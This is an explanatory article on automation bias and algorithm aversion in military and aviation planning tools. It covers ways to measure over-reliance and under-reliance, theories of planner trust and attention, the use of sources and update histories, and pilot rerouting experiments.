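# Over-reliance and under-reliance on automated planning tools, and the use of sources and update histories as remedies

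## Planning tools and what it means to rely on them too much or too little

A planning tool is software that proposes or assembles a plan, such as a delivery route, a flying schedule or a list of targets, for a person to accept, change or reject. It is a kind of decision support system, a term for any software that informs or recommends a person's decisions. Over-reliance means following the tool when its plan is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when its plan is right. Both errors occur wherever people plan with software, but they matter a good deal to armed forces, which plan every day, under time pressure, using information that changes while they work.

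### What operational planning involves

Operational planning is the work of deciding which units go where, when and with what. No commander can absorb everything relevant to these decisions, so a staff divides up the material and reports its judgments. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes the sequence. The staff first analyses the mission's aim, constraints and resources. It then develops several candidate plans, called courses of action, and tests them by wargame or simulation. The commander picks one.

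The joint air tasking cycle, through which the United States military plans a day of air operations, shows how much has to fit together. Its main product is the air tasking order, a directive that normally covers 24 hours of flying. The order gives each mission its aircraft, call signs, target, times over the target, radio frequencies and refuelling arrangements, down to the amount of fuel each tanker passes to each aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lay out the 72 hours of work behind it:

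- From 72 to 60 hours before the flying day begins, planners turn the commander's guidance into a directive for air operations.
- From 60 to 36 hours, they develop and nominate targets and rank them in a single list.
- From 48 to 18 hours, they choose weapons for each target, match the weapons to aircraft, and then spread the available aircraft and crews over all the missions. The result is the master air attack plan.
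- From 18 to 12 hours, they translate that plan into the order itself, along with special instructions for the crews and a scheme for sharing the airspace.

Crews carry out the order on the flying day, and assessment of the results informs the next target list. Each day needs its own order, which takes three days, so staffs are normally preparing three orders while crews fly a fourth. The 72-hour length is a convention dating from the Vietnam War. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *The Tasking Cycle*, planning "generally" begins 72 hours ahead, and the length may vary by theater.

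The choices are hard because they depend on one another. If the target is a building, the right weapon depends on whether the commander wants to disable the building temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy its contents. The weapon narrows the choice of aircraft. The aircraft needs a crew and perhaps an escort and electronic jamming, and all the aircraft involved need tankers. The best match is often unavailable for some targets, so planners repeat the process. The target list locks at 36 hours, and adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the tankers and escorts of both missions and then of others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it is impractical for people to work through those changes in the time available, except in the simplest cases. A planning tool therefore looks attractive for this sort of job.

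### What the tools do, and which ones were in use by late 2026

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-enabled decision support system by six functions. The first of their two case studies, about keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition, makes these functions easier to picture.

The system *ingests* stock reports from the batteries, planned fire missions and data on the state of the roads. It uses this data to *generate* information for particular users. A logistics planner, for example, can see which units will probably run short and how they could be resupplied. The system *enables* users to build their own displays and reports. It *automates* steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending the order once a person has approved it. It *shares* its data with other authorised users and *interfaces* directly with older military systems, so nobody has to retype figures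 from one system into another.

The generate function makes a decision support system a planning tool when its output is a proposed plan. The other five functions also matter for reliance. If a wrong stock figure enters at the ingest stage, sharing spreads it to every other user, and automation leaves less time for anyone to notice it. The two authors note that stock reports of this kind already have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

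The full resupply tool is their proposal and does not exist. They do not think software suits every part of planning. They expect large gains in allocating aircraft to missions, which resembles the scheduling problem that parcel companies solve by algorithm every day. But they think choosing weapons and planning a mission's tactics still require experienced people.

Three systems dominated American military use and official announcements by late 2026.

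**Maven Smart System** is a command-and-control platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery. It gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intelligence reports and marks possible targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* also describes a planning function, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. In a March 2026 letter, the deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent line of the defence budget, by the end of September, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which drew on a Reuters text.

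Use of the Maven Smart System grew fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands from 1 October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and by late November the Coast Guard was also pursuing it, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Its uses have also spread beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The user counts include everyone with a reason to open the software and don't show how many people act on a plan it proposes.

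**GenAI.mil** is a portal to commercial chatbots. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model at the end of August 2026. The models may handle sensitive but unclassified material, and the military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work that includes planning and logistics. A Pentagon official claimed more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The portal belongs on the list with the reservation that a chatbot is a planning tool only when someone uses it to plan, as when an officer asks it for a convoy schedule.

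**Agent Network** is the newest of the three. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* dates the launch to 25 June 2026 and describes a network of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, which will recommend courses of action. The official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network will give commanders options "within seconds" and does not select or strike targets on its own. It also mentions testing throughout "development and fielding". These sources establish that the network was launched, but not that any headquarters was using it to plan operations.

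Units also build smaller tools on top of these platforms. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that embeds with units to build such tools, so more than three planning tools are in use.

### Measuring the two errors

An output is either right or wrong, and the planner either follows it or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Appropriate reliance means following the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones, case by case. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 200 recommendations, of which 170 are right and 30 are wrong, and the planner follows 150 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones.

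| | Planner follows | Planner rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | 150 (appropriate reliance) | 20 (under-reliance) | 170 |
| **Output wrong** | 24 (over-reliance) | 6 (appropriate reliance) | 30 |
| **Total** | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The two rates have different denominators. Over-reliance is the share of *wrong* outputs that the planner follows, here 24/30, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of *right* outputs that the planner rejects, here 20/170, or about 12%. The same planner therefore commits both faults, and becoming less trusting overall would not obviously help. The planner accepts 88% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so the decision to accept depends very little on whether the recommendation is right.

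The overall agreement rate doesn't show any of this. The planner agrees with the tool in 174 of 200 cases, or 87%, which looks like well-judged trust because the tool is right 85% of the time. A second planner who followed all 170 right recommendations and only 4 of the 30 wrong ones would have the same agreement rate, but an over-reliance rate of 13% and no under-reliance. The two planners would look identical in a log that records only how often users click "accept".

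Now compare the first planner with somebody who accepts everything unread. Blind acceptance produces 30 errors. If rejecting a right recommendation counts as an error, the planner makes 24 + 20 = 44. The review caught 6 bad recommendations and threw away 20 good ones, so on this count it did net harm. Whether it *should* count that way depends on what happens after the rejection. A planner who discards a good route and finds another good route has lost some time; one who discards it and sends the convoy over a worse road has lost more. Let *c* be the cost of a wrongly rejected recommendation, as a fraction of the cost of a wrongly followed one. The planner's errors then cost 24 + 20*c*, against 30 for blind acceptance, and the review pays for itself only if *c* is below 0.3. (This assumes that whatever replaces a rejected bad recommendation is sound, which is generous.)

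If the planner's rates of rejecting good and bad recommendations stay the same, a more accurate tool means that review discards more good recommendations for each bad one it catches. With a tool that is right 190 times out of 200, review would catch 2 bad recommendations and discard about 22 good ones. This doesn't justify abolishing review, because one of the 2 might be a strike on a hospital, and a simple count of errors gives that the same weight as a late fuel truck.

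All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs were right. In an experiment, the researcher knows because they planted the errors. For real plans, the standard is less clear. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which software built courses of action in under a minute and scored 97% for viability, against 48% for human planners who took about 19 minutes. Viability meant roughly that the plan could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. A vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, and one operator still called the output an "80 percent solution". A viable plan can still be a poor one, so the measured rate of over-reliance depends partly on whether the researcher scores viability or quality.

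Incident reports from the field are also likely to contain much more over-reliance than under-reliance, regardless of how common each really is. If a planner follows a bad plan, the result may become visible, but if a planner rejects a good one, nobody carries it out, and usually nobody finds out that it would have worked.

For the same reason, an override, in which a person changes or rejects a tool's output, is not necessarily an error. The planner may know something that is missing from the data. Overrides are also often partial. For example, an officer might keep the schedule but change one tanker. To score a partial override, a researcher has to treat the plan as a set of separate items, each right or wrong and each kept or changed.

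### Commission, omission and aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, the tool proposes a strike on a site that has since been added to the no-strike list, and the planner approves it. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. For example, two missions need the same tanker at the same hour, the software raises no warning, and the planner does not check the tanker schedule by hand, as they once would have.

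The fourfold table captures errors of commission but mostly misses errors of omission, because a list of recommendations does not show what the tool missed. To count omissions, a researcher needs a different denominator, the problems that the tool should have flagged but did not. The 80% in the example covers commission only, and a study that reports only the advice people followed may understate how much they rely on the tool. One of the risks that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list, that officers may check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", would produce omissions in particular.

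Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is known to be better than the alternative. It is one possible cause of under-reliance, and automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance don't identify the cause. A planner may follow a bad plan because they trust the software too much or because they have only four minutes left, and both cases are counted as over-reliance.

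### Where a fact came from, and when it changed

A plan depends on many small factual claims, and a planner deciding whether to accept it may need to know about one of them. For example, a resupply plan might send trucks across a bridge that the tool's map lists as passable.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, who or what processed it, and when. For the bridge, the record might show that an engineer patrol inspected the deck at 06:00 on Monday and reported by radio, and that a logistics clerk entered the report at 07:30. Source transparency means showing the user this record for the information used to produce an output.

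An update history records when a piece of information or a plan changed, who changed it, and what the previous version was. For example, the entry for the same bridge read "closed, deck damaged" until 07:30 on Monday. An imagery analyst had entered that on Saturday from drone video.

The two overlap, since both contain times, but the times can differ in ways that matter. If someone copies Monday's report into another system on Wednesday, the new entry may carry Wednesday's date, making a two-day-old observation look fresh. If the river floods on Tuesday, "passable" becomes stale information, meaning that it was true when the clerk recorded it but may no longer be, and the word itself doesn't show this.

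Air planners already have a version of this problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staffs have recently built their target lists mostly in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different commands because classification rules and poor communications prevent them from sharing one file. When new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy can't tell that anything has changed, and the resulting strike can kill civilians or friendly troops.

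Missing history can also lead a planner to rely on a tool too little. An officer who remembers that a bridge was closed on Saturday may reject a good route across it on Monday, unless the entry shows that an engineer has inspected the bridge since.

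## Theories of why planners accept or reject a tool's output

The right remedy for over-reliance depends on its cause. A planner who was too busy to read a bad tanker schedule needs different help from one who studied it but had no practical way to tell it was wrong. Most theories of over-reliance and under-reliance come from research on cockpits, control rooms and forecasting, so applying them to planning staffs takes some inference.

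### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in 1997, calling over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". They argued that misuse depends on the person's workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how clearly it displays its state. Disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which become more frequent when designers ignore the base rate, or how often the condition the alarm should detect actually occurs.

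Suppose a tool screens 1,000 planned missions for tanker conflicts, and 10 of them have one. The tool flags 90% of the real conflicts and 5% of the sound missions. That gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are real. A planner who dismisses every alert will be correct on about 85% of them but will miss all 9 conflicts the tool found.

Making the alarm less sensitive causes the tool to miss more conflicts. Planners who discover this go back to the raw tanker schedules, which takes time from their other work. Two tools with the same overall accuracy can therefore have opposite effects on planners, depending on whether their errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, note that the best setting for an aid working alone was not the best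 for the person and the aid together.

Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without enough regard for the effect on the people involved. People are left with whatever the software doesn't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, opens with observations that describe an extreme case. Software merges many steps that each used to involve a person into one output, and the user only has to judge whether to rely on the system.

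### Trust, and how closely it follows the tool's ability

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, so either can occur without the other. A planner may trust a routing tool but have no time to start it, or distrust it but follow it because the only alternative is to plan the route from scratch. Still, people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. The theory therefore predicts over-reliance where trust exceeds the tool's ability and under-reliance where trust falls short of it.

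Lee and See call this match *calibration*, but a planner can be well calibrated on average and still make bad decisions. For example, a tool's convoy routes might be right 98% of the time on paved roads and 70% of the time on tracks, with equal numbers of each. A planner who gives every route 84% confidence is right on average, but that confidence doesn't show which routes most need checking. This planner lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, the degree to which trust changes when ability changes. They add *specificity*, which can concern functions (trusting the tool's routes but doubting its fuel estimates) or time (trusting the routes on Monday but not on Tuesday, after the river has flooded).

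Lee and See list three kinds of information that could give a planner this finer sort of trust: *performance* (what the automation does and how well it has done it), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why it was built). Trust that depends on only one of these is fragile. A planner who knows only that the tool has been right for a month can't tell which of its outputs to doubt after a failure. If they know that the routes come from a map updated weekly, they can distrust the routes near a recent flood and keep using the others.

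Information about process may be hard to get for tools that use machine learning. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that some systems are understandable in principle but have too many internal connections for anyone to trace in practice, and that others are opaque even to their developers. Users of such tools have to rely more on past performance, which, according to Lee and See, leaves their trust fragile.

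Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This fits poorly with a simple version of the trust theory, in which trusting people are more careless. One explanation they offer is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well the automation is working.

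### Attention and the difficulty of verification

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put more weight on attention. A planner usually has several jobs at once and can save effort by checking less carefully when a tool's output is nearly always right. On this account, errors of commission and omission both happen because the planner didn't look at information that would have exposed the problem. Workload and time pressure matter, and so does the form of the output. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), Parasuraman and Manzey report more bias when a tool recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis, and more when users get no indication of confidence for each case. A planning tool that proposes a complete plan with no confidence figures has both features.

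Parasuraman and Manzey also describe complacency and automation bias as responses to "overtrust", so their account partly overlaps with the trust account. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the user follows the tool without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when a planner never opens the tanker schedule. In the strong form, the user knows about the contradicting evidence and follows the tool anyway, as when a planner reads the schedule, sees the clash and assumes the software is right.

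Trust may matter most under some conditions and attention under others. Jovchevski and colleagues describe studies by Skitka and colleagues that tested whether people who believe computers make better decisions are more likely to follow bad advice. The link was strong when information contradicting the advice was easy to see. It was fairly weak in later work, and Skitka and colleagues argued that effort and vigilance matter far more than belief when that information is hard to get.

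Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review found automation bias in single tasks, such as looking for cancer in medical images or reading a computer-interpreted electrocardiogram, as well as in multitasking, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as its cause. They argue that the difficulty of verification, meaning the mental work needed to establish whether an output is right, helps explain why the bias occurs in single tasks.

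Some parts of a plan are much easier to check than others. Adding up the fuel that one tanker is due to give its receivers is arithmetic. Checking whether the tool has allocated all the aircraft well means redoing much of the work that the staff wanted the tool to do. Lyell and Coiera's account predicts that planners will catch errors in the fuel total but miss errors in the allocation, even when they have no other work or distractions. The ICRC similarly observes that users of complex machine-learning systems may be "willing, yet simply unable to engage meaningfully with the output". If the difficulty of checking is the problem, telling planners to be more careful will achieve little, and making checks easier should help more.

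### Rejection after a visible mistake

The accounts so far are mostly about accepting too much, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied the opposite error. Participants chose whether to tie their incentives to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm perform, and so had seen it err, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

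This reaction counts as aversion rather than ordinary learning because it is too large for the evidence. If a tool has been wrong 2 times in 100 and errs again, its error rate rises from 2% to about 3%. A planner whose own schedules are wrong 10% of the time should rely on the tool almost as much as before, but Dietvorst and colleagues' account predicts that many will rely on it much less.

It's unclear how far this aversion carries over from forecasts to plans. A forecast's mistakes become visible once the outcome is known, whereas a mediocre plan may never look like a mistake. Aversion should therefore be strongest for outputs that planners can soon compare with events, such as predicted arrival times. Planners can also usually edit what a tool proposes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can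 modify it, even slightly. This suggests that planners should resist an editable plan less than a fixed one, though their edits may make it worse.

### When an item is worth checking

To say that a planner checks too little, one needs some idea of how much checking would be right. A 2002 book chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, treats the use of automation as a choice between alternatives with different utilities, and lists misjudging those utilities among the causes of both errors. The same approach works for checking. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes uncaught, and *k* the cost of a check that catches every error. Checking is worthwhile when

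*p* × *L* > *k*

In an invented example, a plan has 100 items, an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes, and a check takes 6 minutes. The planner should check any item whose chance of error exceeds 6/200, or 3%. Ninety items are fresh, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the other ten are old, each with a 15.5% chance. The plan therefore contains 0.45 + 1.55 = 2 errors on average, a rate of 2%.

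A planner who knows only the average expects to lose 0.02 × 200 = 4 minutes per unchecked item. A check takes 6 minutes, so the planner correctly checks nothing. If the display shows the items' ages, the same planner expects to lose 1 minute on each fresh item and 31 minutes on each old one, and checks the ten old ones.

| Items checked | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to uncaught errors | Total |
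|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Ten at random | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| The ten old ones | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| All 100 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Showing the ages saves 250 minutes, although the tool is no more accurate and the planner is no more diligent. In Lee and See's terms, a planner who works from the average has perfect calibration but no resolution, and the lack of resolution accounts for the difference. Ten random checks do slightly worse than none, so urging planners to check more without telling them where could backfire.

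Reading the ages also takes time, and would cancel the saving if it took more than 2.5 minutes per item. Knowing the ages helps only if it moves some item's estimated chance of error across the 3% threshold. If the old items were wrong 2.9% of the time, a planner who saw every age would still check nothing. The threshold is lower when a failure would waste more time. If an item's failure would waste 20,000 minutes, checking it is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.03%, so even the fresh items would be worth checking.

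The calculation leaves out several things that matter in a headquarters, including that real checks are imperfect. If a check catches only half the errors, checking an old item saves 15.5 minutes on average, which is still more than the 6 minutes the check takes, but the total rises from 150 to 305 minutes. If checks catch fewer than about 19% of errors, even the old items aren't worth checking. A check can also lead the planner to reject a correct item.

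Errors may also be correlated. Suppose all ten old items come from one report and are either all right or all wrong. Checking one item then settles all ten, and the total falls to 96 minutes, provided that the planner knows about the common source and doesn't check the item against another copy of the same report. The chance that at least one old item is wrong drops from 81% with independent errors to 15.5% with a common source, but in that case all ten are wrong. A plan might still work with one bridge closed but fail with ten closed, in which case 200 minutes per error is too low.

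The way blame is assigned makes the planner's interests differ from the operation's. The planner spends the 6 minutes checking, while the convoy usually loses the 200. If the planner feels only a tenth of that loss, checking an old item is worth 3.1 minutes to them, so they won't do it. Planners can also be blamed for the override itself. An officer who expects more criticism for rejecting a good plan than for following a bad one has a reason to accept doubtful items, and an officer who expects the reverse has a reason to reject sound ones.

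Time pressure also limits checking. With only 30 minutes available, and each check taking 6 minutes, the planner can check five of the old items, and the total is 275 minutes. Wood and Rebera argue that judgment is itself a finite resource, so a tired planner's tenth check of the day may be worse than the first.

### Why a more accurate tool can let more errors through

The number of uncaught errors is the number of errors the tool makes times the share that people miss. If a tool gets 5% of 10,000 items wrong and planners catch 80% of the 500 errors, 100 get through. A better tool that gets 2% wrong makes only 200 errors, but if planners now catch only 40% of them, 120 get through. More errors get through with the better tool because the share that planners miss tripled, from 20% to 60%, while the error rate fell only by a factor of 2.5.

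Planners would catch a smaller share of errors partly because of limits on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. People tend to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they spend on a task, and motivation doesn't reliably prevent this. In typical laboratory studies, 2% to 5% of events are signals, and in real work the share may be lower still. A planner reviewing output that is wrong 0.5% of the time would meet one error in 200 items on average, so most of a long review would consist of confirming correct items.

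Experience can also mislead planners about a tool's reliability. If a tool is wrong 0.5% of the time, a planner who checks 100 items has a 61% chance of finding no errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is still 13%. Finding no errors in 100 items is therefore weak evidence of which error rate the tool has, but planners can easily mistake it for proof that checking is pointless.

But missing more errors can also be sensible. Suppose, as before, that a check takes 6 minutes and a missed error wastes 200, and that every item carries the same risk. If the tool is wrong 4% of the time, the planner should check everything, which takes 600 minutes per 100 items and lets no errors through. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, the planner should check nothing. Two errors then get through on average, but the total time lost falls to 400 minutes. In the example of fading vigilance, planners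 are worse off because they review everything under both tools, spending the same effort but letting more errors through.

A count of uncaught errors therefore can't show complacency by itself. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes a related point about a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention and identifies the best one. When the researchers applied it to earlier data, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored at a higher cost than necessary. But their monitoring grew more efficient over time, which the researchers thought was inconsistent with blaming complacency for the poor overall performance. The best sampling strategy in their model didn't depend on the automation's reliability, whereas under the rule above a lower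 error rate justifies less checking. Because the benchmark depends on the assumed costs, anyone who calls a planner complacent ought to state them.

### Observations that would separate the theories

Many observations fit several of these accounts. A planner who follows a wrong plan at the end of a busy shift may have trusted the tool highly, had little attention to spare, found the plan difficult to check, or made a reasonable bet that went badly. Researchers need situations in which the accounts predict different results.

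| Competing explanations | What to change or record | Results that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Too much trust, or too little attention | Cut the planner's other work and leave the tool alone | Errors fall sharply if attention was the problem, and hardly move if trust was |
| Divided attention, or difficult verification | Give the planner a single task and vary how hard its outputs are to check | Errors disappear if divided attention was the cause, and persist for the hard checks if verification was |
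| Proportionate learning, or algorithm aversion | Show the same mistake by a tool and by a human planner with equal records | Confidence falls equally under proportionate learning, and further for the tool under aversion |
| Fading vigilance, or deliberate economy | Follow detection through a session, then raise the stakes | Detection declines during the session if vigilance is fading. Under deliberate economy, checking is low from the start and rises with the stakes |

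Records of what planners opened before they decided would only partly help with the first comparison. Inattention is a poor explanation if a planner opened and read the contradicting report but followed the tool anyway. A planner who never opened it may have been too busy, or may have trusted the tool so much that looking seemed unnecessary. Changing the workload is a better way to separate those two possibilities.

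How far distrust spreads after a failure also matters. If a bad route makes a planner reject the tool's fuel estimates as well, Lee and See would say the planner's trust has low functional specificity. Rejecting the estimates would be reasonable, though, if both outputs used the same faulty map, so an experimenter has to make sure they don't.

Errors of commission and omission also need separate tests. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues looked at the first failure after a run of correct performance. They compared incorrect advice, which they link to automation bias, with missing advice, which they link to complacency. If planners who follow wrong advice also tend to miss problems that the tool didn't flag, a common cause such as attention becomes more plausible. If different planners make the two kinds of error, a single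 theory of over-reliance probably won't explain both.

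## Laboratory experiments with planning tasks

In many experiments on automation bias, people try to detect something, such as an engine fault or a tumour on a scan. Planning differs because there are usually several workable plans, and nobody finds out straight away how good the chosen one was. In a smaller group of experiments, people made or revised a plan with a tool's help. The most detailed of these is about airline flights.

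### Rerouting a flight around a storm

Airline crews often change their route after take-off because of weather, traffic or a mechanical fault. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a tool for this job. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. The tool showed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the fuel, arrival time and distance for up to four routes. It came in three versions, which differed in who proposed the route:

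- With sketching only, the pilot drew each route by clicking on navigation points, and the software filled in the altitudes, fuel and times.
- With suggestions on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With automatic suggestions, a proposed route was already on the screen when the case opened. The software had chosen it using default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The pilot could still request other routes or sketch them.

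Ten pilots used each version. After about 90 minutes of training, they worked through four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

The researchers designed the third case so that the tool's suggestion would be poor. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced storms scattered over a wide area, and the tool suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, so these two might have merged, but the tool treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, and the tool suggested it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

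| Pilots out of 10 | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the tool's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: went north, the faster side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

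All ten pilots with automatic suggestions saw the poor route in Case 3, and four chose it, an over-reliance rate of 40%. The suggestion may not have caused all four choices, because one pilot in the sketching-only group drew the same route himself. Another pilot in that group went all the way around the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

With ten pilots per group, the gap between one and four could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least this large if the suggestion had no effect. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment would need about 32 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

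Case 1 gives stronger evidence that suggestions changed pilots' choices. In each group that could get suggestions, nine of ten pilots took the tool's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But the tool's route was reasonable, so following it wasn't over-reliance.

### How the suggestion changed what pilots considered

Most of the pilots who accepted the poor route in Case 3 had done some checking. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the tool's route without considering that the forecast around it might be wrong. One of them said in the debriefing that he would have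 preferred the western route.

The screens pilots opened explain little of the difference. All 30 looked at the radar in Case 3, and the three groups looked at broadly similar kinds of weather information throughout. One clear exception was Case 1, where all ten sketching-only pilots displayed the airways but only five of those with automatic suggestions did. The think-aloud recordings mostly showed a difference in how pilots reasoned about the same weather, which a log of screen views would have missed.

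Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a particular step in Case 1. The pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route separately. At one navigation point near the edge of the storm, they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north longer. To decide, they zoomed in, saw how close the direct leg came to the storm, and began to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Six of them chose a more cautious route than the tool's. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the whole route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

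The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't noticed that this would matter in Case 1, which they describe as the same oversight made by the pilots with automatic suggestions. They also consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design, because it doesn't identify the step where a pilot stopped questioning the forecast.

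Sketching also had drawbacks. The software's suggestions led pilots towards a risky route in Case 3, but in Case 2 they helped pilots avoid a slow one. The Case 2 flight, from Oakland to Joliet, could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map. Only three of the ten pilots who could request suggestions looked at the winds, but nine of the ten went north because the software had already included the wind in its calculations.

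Some pilots also lost track of which weather map they were looking at, and planned the first part of the flight from the forecast instead of the current weather. One sketching-only pilot avoided the west because the forecast showed storms just south of Pueblo, although there were none at the time. He planned one leg at a time from that point, and was the pilot who arrived at the poor eastern route without any suggestion.

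The researchers then ran the experiment with airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes that experiment as identical except for its 27 participants. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) used results from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. They concluded that seeing a suggestion early in their own evaluation affects how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. The pilots appear to be the 1994 group, so the new evidence comes from the dispatchers.

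This is a problem for the usual safeguard of leaving the final decision to an experienced person. Smith and colleagues call a tool "brittle" when it fails in situations that its designers didn't anticipate or had deliberately simplified. The person is supposed to catch those failures, but if they see the tool's answer before forming their own view of the weather, the tool's picture of the situation may influence that view.

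### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it. In Case 3, it would mean that pilots treated the eastern route as the default and looked for faults mainly in the alternatives. That fits what several of them did, but there are other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the pilots had come to trust the tool. Its suggestions in the first two cases were good, and nearly all the pilots who received automatic suggestions had followed them. Every pilot got the cases in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a plan first from the effect of having recently seen two good ones. Giving half the pilots the poor case first would have helped separate the two.

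Another possible explanation is that people simplify hard choices by rejecting an option over a single fault. The pilot who reached the eastern route by himself did something like this, with no suggested plan to anchor on. In the automatic group, the same habit would have ruled out every route except the tool's.

In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman looked more directly at whether trust explains errors of this kind. They used long-distance truck dispatch as a stand-in for the work of military analysts who plan routes around available assets, distances and target priorities. Participants checked the quality of plans in four scenarios, each with a simulated tool that recommended how to allocate the trucks. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%.

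Participants trusted the less accurate tools less, but their checking was still significantly less accurate with any imperfect tool than with a perfect one. People who reported more experience with route planning and AI algorithms also did worse. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants may have anchored on the tool's wrong answers even though they had judged its reliability sensibly.

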